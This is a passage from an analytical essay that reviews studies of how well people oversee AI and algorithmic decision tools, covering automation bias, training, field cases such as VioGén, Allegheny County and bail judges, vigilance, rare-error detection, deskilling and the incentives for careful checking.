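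A hospital that wants fewer misdiagnoses can reasonably use the cues if they work on the errors its system really makes. But the physicians and the three models produced the improvement together, so it is weak evidence of how well the physicians would oversee ChatGPT on their own.

### Early errors, extra effort and attitudes to AI

Besides cues on the screen, other parts of the working arrangement might affect whether people notice errors, and so might the choice of overseer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied both in a much larger experiment, though not with professionals. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had in fact written the figures and planted errors of the kinds that language models make. Each person checked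 ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which contained an error.

Some people saw three correct figures first, and others saw three wrong ones. This made no meaningful difference to how they handled the remaining seven. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* reports a similar result for physicians: the order of correct and incorrect diagnoses did not affect how readily they accepted them. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that a few early failures will make its overseers more careful. Early errors can only do that if people notice them, and even then three may be too few.

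Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it wrong. The extra step made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct (in signal detection terms, it raised their criterion), and accuracy barely changed (68% with the extra step, 66% without). Beck and colleagues suggest having someone else make the correction, so that the person who judges an output has no reason to prefer one verdict. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect.

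Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured, including age and sex. About 1,200 of the participants had filled in a questionnaire about these attitudes a week earlier. Those who viewed AI less favourably missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures.

The sceptics' greater accuracy does not show that they make better overseers. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so a general readiness to reject was enough to raise accuracy. Rejecting every figure would have scored 57%, and accepting every figure 43%. In a job where one output in seventy is wrong, the same readiness could easily lower accuracy. The sceptics may also have had higher sensitivity, but their accuracy does not establish it.

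Catch rates varied widely with the kind of error. People caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Only 21% of people recognised that one figure was correct, which required knowing two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. An overall catch rate would depend heavily on how many errors of each kind the researchers had planted.

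The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence of automation bias, and adds that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Zwaan and colleagues' objection applies here too, since all the participants believed the figures came from an AI. The link with attitudes to AI suggests that the source mattered to participants, but people who distrust AI may also check everything more carefully.

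### What AI training has been shown to do

Every physician in both trials by Qazi and colleagues had taken an AI course, so the trials don't measure the effect of the training. An untrained group given the same faulty recommendations might also have lost 14 points, or it might have lost 30. The trials do show that 20 hours of instruction, including practice in critical evaluation, does not make a physician safe from an AI's errors.

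Measuring the effect of training requires comparing trained people with untrained people, and most experiments that do this involve students. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school a text about ChatGPT. Some read only a general introduction. Others spent about four minutes reading a longer version that also covered how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. All the students then solved eight maths puzzles with real ChatGPT answers, half of which were wrong. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the group averages.

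| | General introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 44% | 51% |
| Correct answers rejected | 19% | 37% |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The rise in rejected correct answers was statistically significant, but the rise in rejected wrong answers was not. The longer text seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT in general without helping them tell which answers were wrong. With so few students, the fall in d′ could be due to chance. Students who read the longer text still felt that they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

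Across both groups, students rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times.

Urging people to be sceptical may be no better. Peters and Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and made the advice worse as the experiment went on. Telling them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it, according to TRR 318, the German research centre where Peters and Scharlau work.

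Other studies have been more favourable. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people accepted less of an AI's wrong advice after reading a short warning that it performs worse on unfamiliar data. In another, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text made people less likely to accept wrong advice and less likely to reject correct advice, which is consistent with improved sensitivity. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy course made students better at regulating their use of a language model in a science task.

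The evidence on AI knowledge is weaker for clinicians. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar" with it. Nobody assigned these clinicians to learn about machine learning, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. And the Greek teachers who deferred to the harsh AI scores were the ones confident with technology.

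Some training can therefore improve how students handle AI advice, and some makes them reject more of it indiscriminately. Whether a course helps professionals catch more errors is still unknown. A hospital could find out by randomly choosing which physicians take the course first, then testing everyone on the same mixture of sound and faulty recommendations. The test needs to include sound recommendations because physicians who had only become more suspicious would also reject more of the faulty ones.

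## When professionals override AI advice, do they override the right cases?

Tests with planted errors show how professionals handle bad AI advice. Records from real work could show whether they do as well when their decisions affect people's lives, but these records are easy to misread.

Police in Spain use VioGén to estimate how likely a woman who reports violence by her partner or former partner is to be attacked again. An officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent, and the software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. The level determines how much police protection she receives. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm auditor Eticas, reported that officers left the score unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas had no access to the system's data and took the figure from a 2014 study. Officials have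 since given a similar figure, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

Eticas concluded that officers were deferring to the system instead of using their own judgement. That may well be true, but the 95% agreement rate does not show it, because it doesn't measure whether officers changed the right scores.

The figure also leaves out disagreement by officers who thought a score was too high. At the time of the audit, officers could raise a score but not lower it, so these officers would appear in the records as having agreed with the score.

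The New York Times found that about 8% of women scored at negligible risk and 14% of those scored at low risk have reported being harmed again, and that 55 of the women in a judicial review of 98 killings had one of these two scores. These figures show that the tool can badly underestimate risk, but not how many of its errors the officers could have caught. If 14 in 100 low-risk women are harmed again, an officer can help only by spotting something that distinguishes those 14 from the other 86.

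Judging the officers requires knowing which scores were wrong given the information available at the time. A software fault in the United States gave researchers something close to that knowledge.

### A fault in a child-welfare tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. One model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and another whether someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

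Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 reports to see what workers did when the displayed score was correct, too low or too high.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. If they had only followed the display, the two rates would have been the same. If an investigation counts as a rejection of the displayed score, these rates give a d′ of about 0.8. The displayed removal score hardly affected how often workers investigated reports that should have carried the "mandatory" label, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

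They hadn't been ignoring the tool, either. After its introduction, they still investigated around 45% of all reports, but they investigated 71% of those with a correct removal score of at least 18, up from 58%.

This is the strongest field evidence in favour of human overseers. The workers were trained, the decisions were real, and nobody had planted the errors or told them to look for any.

They were less good at correcting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only among the highest scores, where workers investigated 66% of all reports labelled "mandatory" and 57% of those mislabelled that way. Perhaps the workers preferred an unnecessary investigation to leaving a child in danger. But professionals do not always err towards caution. When human errors produced incorrect sentencing recommendations in Maryland, judges tended to discount those that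 were too harsh and accept those that were too lenient for violent offenders.

The hotline workers also had an unusually good chance of catching errors. They heard the call and could look up the correct records, including facts that the tool had read as zero. They had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start after it was introduced would do as well. The tool showed only a score. If it had also shown the facts behind the score, workers might have noticed the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

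The correct score is what the tool would have displayed without the fault, which may not reflect the child's actual situation. Workers could compensate for a wrong score because the call worried them, without suspecting that the software was broken. They did well at output approval, but the tool went on displaying wrong scores. Whoever was responsible for system approval might have discovered the fault sooner by asking why workers were investigating so many low-scoring reports.

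### When nobody learns the outcome

De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked the hotline workers' decisions against what happened next. Among investigated reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score underestimated the risk, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the hotline workers had good reasons for their choices. But the comparison covers only the families they chose to investigate, and nobody knows what social workers would have found in the rest.

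The decision determines which outcomes anyone sees, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. Suppose a bank's AI system recommends approving 1,000 loans, and a loan officer refuses 50 of them. Of the 950 borrowers who get their loans, 38 fail to repay. To judge whether the officer refused the right loans, the bank would need to know which of the other 50 borrowers would have repaid, and it will never learn that.

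| If they had received loans | A skilled officer | An officer choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants who would not have repaid | 20 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Hit rate | 34% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | 3% | 5% |
| What the bank's records show | 50 refusals, 38 unpaid loans | 50 refusals, 38 unpaid loans |

If the officer instead approves an applicant whom the system recommended refusing, the bank learns whether the borrower repays, and so whether that override was right. But it doesn't learn how many good applicants the officer refused on the system's advice. The bank can therefore score some of the overrides but cannot calculate a hit rate.

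With VioGén, an officer's decision can also change the outcome. If an officer raises a woman's score and nobody attacks her, the extra protection may have saved her, or she may never have been in danger. Randomly withholding protection would distinguish between these explanations, but it would be indefensible.

Researchers have several ways around the problem. In Allegheny County, they used the recalculated score as a substitute answer key. In medicine, a panel of experts can provide one. Where an organisation assigns cases to staff roughly at random, researchers can use lenient staff's decisions to estimate what would have happened to people strict staff turned down.

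*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses random assignment to study bail judges in a large American city, who decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial. The law directs them to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm gives each defendant a risk score and recommends release or detention. When a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have committed misconduct if released.

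Because chance largely determined which judge heard a case, each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The method has three steps, shown here with invented numbers:

1. Take all defendants at or below a certain risk score. Suppose that judges who release 70% of them see misconduct by 10% of those released, judges who release 80% see 11%, and judges who release 90% see 12%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 13% if every defendant in this group went free.
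2. Repeat this for other risk scores. The results show how much misconduct would occur if the algorithm alone decided, releasing everyone up to a given score.
3. Compare each judge with the algorithm at the same overall release rate.

The third step serves the same purpose as separating sensitivity from criterion. A judge who overrides the algorithm only to release more people will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm would at that higher release rate. A judge does better than the algorithm only by making better choices about which defendants to release.

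The weak point is the extension of the line, since it describes a judge more lenient than any in the data. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they drew it in other ways, and when they stopped at the most lenient judge and calculated the best and worst possible outcomes for the remaining defendants.

### Judges who override a risk score

NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes a study of judges' decisions between October 2016 and March 2020. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

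The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but they could not have been identified from a log of overrides. Angelova and colleagues found that better and worse judges overrode it about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups also had similar years of experience, so their credentials would not have helped much either. The one notable difference was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

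The better and worse judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to striking events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants, although that arrest was almost no evidence about the next defendant's risk.

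These results need not contradict those from Allegheny County. The hotline workers were correcting scores calculated from wrong facts, and they could look up the correct facts. The judges had to predict behaviour better than an algorithm that was working normally. An overseer who is good at the first task but bad at the second could protect people when a system breaks down while making its decisions slightly worse the rest of the time. An organisation would want to measure both, because how often the system breaks down determines whether the overseer does more good than harm.

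One could object that judges have aims other than preventing misconduct. Angelova and colleagues reply that, by law, bail judges should consider only the risk of misconduct, and that the results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. This answers much of the objection, but the method would be harder to apply to a job with several legitimate aims, such as that of hotline workers, who also have to consider recent investigations and how many staff are available.

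Judges may also follow advice to protect themselves. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This is consistent with judges expecting less blame if a released defendant committed a crime, because they could point to the recommendation. An overseer with this incentive might recognise a wrong recommendation and still accept it, so their recorded decisions would understate their sensitivity.

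### Counting the same evidence twice

Field records can show that overrides do harm, but they rarely show how the overseer's reasoning went wrong. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) investigated this in an experiment with 180 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. For each possible disease, they estimated its probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

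Most of these diseases have no definitive test. Where one exists, doctors often order it only if a radiologist recommends it, which is the selective-labels problem again. The researchers therefore used the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the answer key. Such a panel can also be wrong, so they repeated the analysis with answer keys built from the participants' own assessments.

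The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. This was despite the radiologists moving their estimates towards those predictions. Their accuracy rose when the AI's prediction was confident and fell when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make them more accurate.

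In theory, extra information should never make a perfect reasoner worse, since they could always disregard it. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with such a reasoner, using a model that can be written as:

log odds after advice = a × log odds before advice + b × evidence added by the AI

The odds are the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. For a perfect reasoner, a and b are both 1, and "evidence added" means only the information in the AI's prediction that the reasoner doesn't already have. The radiologists gave roughly the right weight to their own evidence but too little to the AI's. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

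For example, suppose half of all patients like this one have pneumonia. The radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1. The AI also gives 75%. If each had used separate evidence, the radiologist could multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%. But if both were responding to the same shadow, the AI's estimate adds no information and the probability is still 75%. In that case, a radiologist who treats the evidence as separate but gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight will arrive at 84%, which is still too high.

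Giving the AI too little weight, by itself, only wastes some of its help, but counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist perform worse than they would alone. If a hospital treats patients only when the probability is above 80%, the radiologist in this example will treat a patient who should not be treated.

Shared errors matter for oversight because agreement feels like confirmation. A radiologist who mistakes thickened membrane for blood will probably become more confident if the AI tool makes the same mistake and flags the same spot. Training radiologists to trust the AI more, or less, would not fix this. They would have to learn how often the AI goes wrong on the same images as they do.

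Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it, because the radiologists combined evidence poorly and took longer when they had the AI's predictions. That conclusion holds only as long as radiologists keep making these mistakes, and it concerns average diagnostic quality and time. A hospital that wants someone to notice when the AI breaks down still needs people to look at some of the AI's outputs.

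### Unfairness that no single case reveals

An overseer who knew the right answer in every case would still miss some failures. Suppose a hiring system recommends 60% of men and 50% of equally qualified women. If an overseer reviews its decisions on 20 men and 20 women, it will have recommended 12 of the men and 10 of the women on average, and a gap of two people could easily be chance. The overseer would need to review about 200 of each for the expected gap to be twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling a real difference from chance. Ten overseers who each reviewed 20 men and 20 women would have to combine their results to reach that number.

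An overseer with access to the system can sometimes find discrimination in one case by changing only the applicant's gender and running the application again. This fails if the system discriminates indirectly, for example by marking down career breaks, which more women than men have taken.

The largest experiment discussed here on whether overseers correct this kind of discrimination is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

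The applicants were 528 real people who had already done the relevant task. For the hiring decisions, they had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending decisions, they had said how much of a loan they would pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who solved more sums or repaid more. The researchers had a result for every applicant, including those nobody chose, so they avoided the selective-labels problem.

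About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest saw grades from a discriminatory AI that used both. The discriminatory AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the professionals tended to favour women when they had no AI. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory AI, which also made them less likely to choose Italians.

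When the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, the largest difference the professionals saw, they chose the higher-graded applicant only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That figure covers only these pairs, so it is not their overall rate of agreement with the AI. The grades did influence choices after the researchers had allowed for the applicants' characteristics, but not by much. Gaudeul and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

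The professionals followed both AIs equally, but they followed even the fair one so little that they could hardly have followed the discriminatory one much less. The result is therefore weak evidence that people can't resist a discriminatory system. Still, it provides good evidence that a system's bias can affect decisions even when agreement with it is low.

The experiment tested the professionals' willingness to correct discrimination more than their ability to detect it. The researchers told them that the discriminatory AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a separate grade for each applicant's gender. Most overseers at work would get no such warning and would have to find the pattern themselves.

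Even with the warning, the professionals rated the two AIs as equally fair. Their self-reported reliance on the AI was also not significantly related to how much they actually followed it, so asking overseers whether they resisted a biased system would reveal little.

The professionals had a financial reason not to correct the discrimination, as the averages show.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
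|---|---|---|---|
| Sums solved by the applicants they hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the applicants the AI preferred | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Points repaid by the applicants they lent to | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the applicants the AI preferred | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Participants would have earned more by following the discriminatory AI than by following the fair one. The table probably overstates this advantage, because the researchers had trained the AIs on the same 528 applicants. But the professionals knew they were being paid for results, not fairness. The 13 who gave follow-up interviews generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Many overseers in real companies probably face the same conflict, and training them to spot discrimination would do little to resolve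 it.

Overseers can also introduce their own unfairness. The professionals in this experiment were less likely to choose applicants from the other country, and their stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one. Albright found that lenient algorithmic recommendations in Kentucky widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, partly because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool in Allegheny County did not significantly change racial differences in investigations.

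An organisation can look for unfair overrides even when it cannot tell which ones were right. It can compare how often overseers override the system for men and women, or for Black and white defendants, who received the same score. A difference would show which decisions to examine, but it would not prove discrimination, because the overseers may know something relevant that the score leaves out. The comparison has to cover all the overseers' final decisions, because a system that passed a fairness test before its introduction can still produce unfair results once people choose when to follow it.

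## Does an overseer's competence last when errors are rare?

A test of overseers is usually short, and the people taking it are fresh, expect errors and find plenty of them. At work, the same people may check outputs for hours when only one in a hundred contains an error. They may then miss a larger share of the errors because their attention drifts, they come to expect correct outputs, their skill fades without practice, or careful checking no longer seems worth the effort. These causes are hard to tell apart, but they need different remedies, since a rest break, for example, won't restore a lost skill.

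### Attention during a long watch

Psychologists call the decline in detection during a long watch the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of research on it, starting with Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, in which performance reliably dropped after the first half hour. In three early experiments with about 30 targets an hour, detection fell within two hours from about 85% to 75% in one, and from about 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

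Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes helped considerably. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* reports that even military personnel and experienced meditators have lapses of attention, and recommends changing the work instead of relying on training or willpower. A course that warns overseers about automation bias is therefore unlikely to keep them alert in the third hour of a shift.

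Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether a long watch changes people's criterion or their sensitivity (d′). A 1977 review by Swets found that the criterion almost always became stricter, while sensitivity fell only in some experiments, by about 20%. In 1995, See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in most of the 138 experimental conditions they analysed. Klein and Feltmate point to a third possibility, that people stop paying attention for part of the time.

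Inattention is easy to mistake for a loss of skill. Suppose an attentive overseer rejects 90% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of 2.6 and a c of 0. If their mind wanders for half of the outputs and they accept all of these, the two rates fall to 45% and 5%, which gives a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0.9. The overseer still judges as well as before when they are paying attention. A manager who saw only these scores might order more training, even though the overseer needed more breaks.

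In most vigilance experiments the target appears only briefly, so an observer whose attention lapses for a moment can miss it. Medical images stay on the screen until the reader moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. The vigilance decrement is therefore most relevant to people who watch a live system, such as a driverless vehicle, and less directly to radiologists reading scans.

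### Missing what rarely appears

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage-screening task by Wolfe and colleagues, reducing the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that targets appear in well below 1% of cases in real baggage checks and cancer screening.

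Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily work than in the session, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts the miss rate at up to 30%. The cancers were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. But the radiologists presumably knew that the later session was a study, so rarity may not explain all of it.

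A stricter criterion could account for much of the low-prevalence effect. With the best criterion, an overseer who has a d′ of 2.6 and considers misses and false alarms equally bad would miss 10% of wrong outputs when half of all outputs are wrong, and 70% when 1% are. The miss rate rises even more steeply than in the baggage task, although the overseer's skill stays the same.

Attempts to reduce the effect also suggest a change of criterion. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only adding bursts of trials with frequent targets and with feedback helped, but it also increased false alarms. Better detection alone should not have done that, so the increase suggests that people had become readier to report a target.

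Still, the criterion is probably not the whole explanation. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes get into the habit of responding "absent" and do so too quickly. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people's minds wander more often when targets are rare. Mind wandering would look like a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity, as with the inattentive overseer.

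A hit rate measured in a test with many errors therefore poorly predicts the hit rate at work. Sensitivity should carry over better, as long as the overseer stays attentive. Suppose a radiologist catches 90% of the bleeds in a test where half of the scans contain one. A hospital should expect them to catch a smaller share of the bleeds among scans that RAPID ICH leaves unflagged, where only about one scan in seventy contains a bleed.

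### Skills that AI takes over

Overseers often catch errors by judging the case themselves, which requires being able to do the task. *The oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion piece, claims that better AI weakens oversight because it takes over the work that keeps people practiced at the task. The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited.

The best-known study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the share of these examinations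 in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

That share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. The doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

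The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% before the tool arrived, though this difference was not significant after adjustment. AI usually raises detection, so something may have lowered it whether or not the tool was on. The doctors could also have become less careful both with and without it.

Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. That would be a change in effort, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

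A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was significant after adjustment.

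The two results are compatible. Pedersen and colleagues tested the doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the effect in Poland may be temporary. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a moderate loss. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. They had also gained a year or more of practice, which could have hidden any harm.

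Neither study covers overseers who have relied on AI for ten years or who never learned to do the task without it. The World Economic Forum piece recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise without the autopilot. This is a sensible precaution and would also let a hospital track its doctors' unaided detection rates.

### The price of careful checking

Overseers who are alert and skilled may still decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Bastani and Cachon of the Wharton School modelled this problem and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the more reliable the AI becomes, the more an organisation must pay people to keep checking it.

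Suppose that checking an output takes effort worth €0.50 to the overseer and catches 80% of errors, and that each error that gets through costs the hospital €100. The hospital can't see whether the overseer checks, so it pays a bonus for every output that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong with probability p, checking increases the chance of a bonus by 0.8p. The overseer will therefore check only if:

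bonus × 0.8p ≥ €0.50

| AI error rate (p) | Value of one check to the hospital | Smallest bonus per correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €8.00 | €6.25 |
| 1% | €0.80 | €62.50 |
| 0.1% | €0.08 | €625.00 |

When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a check is worth €0.80 and takes €0.50 of effort, so it is worth doing. But to get the overseer to check, the hospital would have to offer a bonus of €62.50, which it would pay on nearly every output because most are correct. It would lose less money by letting the errors through. When the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, a check is not worth the effort, even if the hospital could see the overseer doing it.

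A fine of €62.50 for each missed error would give the overseer the same incentive and cost the hospital far less, but few people would accept a job in which they might owe their employer money. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) rule out such fines and study bonuses in general. They prove that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the amount needed grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate formulas might slow the growth, but the amount still has no upper limit if pay depends only on accuracy. They propose a bonus for catching planted errors instead, because the employer controls how common those are.

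According to Wharton's summary, an organisation facing this problem might reasonably delay adopting the AI, use it without oversight, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It could also choose an AI with predictable weaknesses, so people know which outputs to check.

These results are about self-interested workers in a mathematical model. Conscience, professional pride or fear of blame may also motivate real overseers to check, and bonuses had mixed results in the experiments with mazes and greenhouse gas figures. The model does explain why an organisation can't assume that paying for good results will lead to careful checking.

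### Needless corrections

Overseers of a reliable system can also do harm by intervening too much. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives three reasons why people working with a more accurate AI often do worse than the AI alone: they want to feel useful, they underestimate the AI, and they trust human judgement more. The article draws on a 2025 paper about highly reliable decision aids by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey.

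A fourth reason is that an overseer who improves one AI's answers can make a better AI's answers worse. Overseer A, who rejects 60% of wrong answers and about 1% of correct ones, improved an AI that made 50 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no answers. Suppose a better AI makes only 10 errors. With the same skill and criterion, A would correct 6 of them but spoil about 10 correct answers, leaving 14 errors. To reduce errors at all, A would have to become stricter about what counts as a fault, and even the best criterion would only reduce them from 10 to about 8. Part of the low-prevalence effect is therefore useful, because it stops overseers from spoiling a good system's work.

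In-Mind suggests several remedies, such as showing the AI's confidence as low, medium or high, telling people which cases it handles badly, and sending them only the cases where they are likely to help, but gives no results from testing these together. The trial in which physicians saw traffic-light ratings gives some support for the first. But if people received only selected cases, nobody would see the errors the AI makes with high confidence.

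### When a better AI makes up for a worse overseer

One could reply that none of this matters much if the AI improves faster than its overseers decline. If all missed errors are equally harmful, the comparison depends on how many get through:

missed errors per 1,000 outputs = 1,000 × AI error rate × (1 − hit rate)

If an AI is wrong in 5% of 1,000 decisions and its overseer catches 60% of the errors, 20 get through. If a new version is wrong 3% of the time, the overseer must catch more than a third of its errors for fewer than 20 to get through. If it is wrong 1% of the time, it makes only 10 errors, so fewer get through than before even if the overseer catches none.

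Some evidence for this reply comes from medicine. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial with 795 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of examinations with AI and 46.6% without. But Budzyń and colleagues warn that such trials may exaggerate the benefit, because using AI may have made the same doctors worse at the examinations without it. The Norwegian trial avoids this problem by comparing doctors' results with AI to their own earlier results. Detection rose from 31.9% to 39.5% among the less experienced doctors but did not improve among the experienced ones.

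The reply fails if the remaining errors are much more harmful than those the new version eliminated. In the example with a 1% error rate, cutting missed errors from 20 to 10 would increase total harm if each one did more than twice as much damage as before.

It can also fail if errors come in bursts. Suppose the new version is wrong 1% of the time on most days, but 30% on one working day in twenty, when a data feed breaks. If the overseer has stopped catching errors, about 25 errors per 1,000 cases now get through on average, more than with the old version. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment in which accurate AI predictions of medical emergencies improved people's performance by 50–60%, but the most inaccurate ones worsened their decisions by more than 100%. An organisation that looks only at average results could miss this danger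 until the system breaks down.

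## Can people judge AI work that they could not have done themselves?

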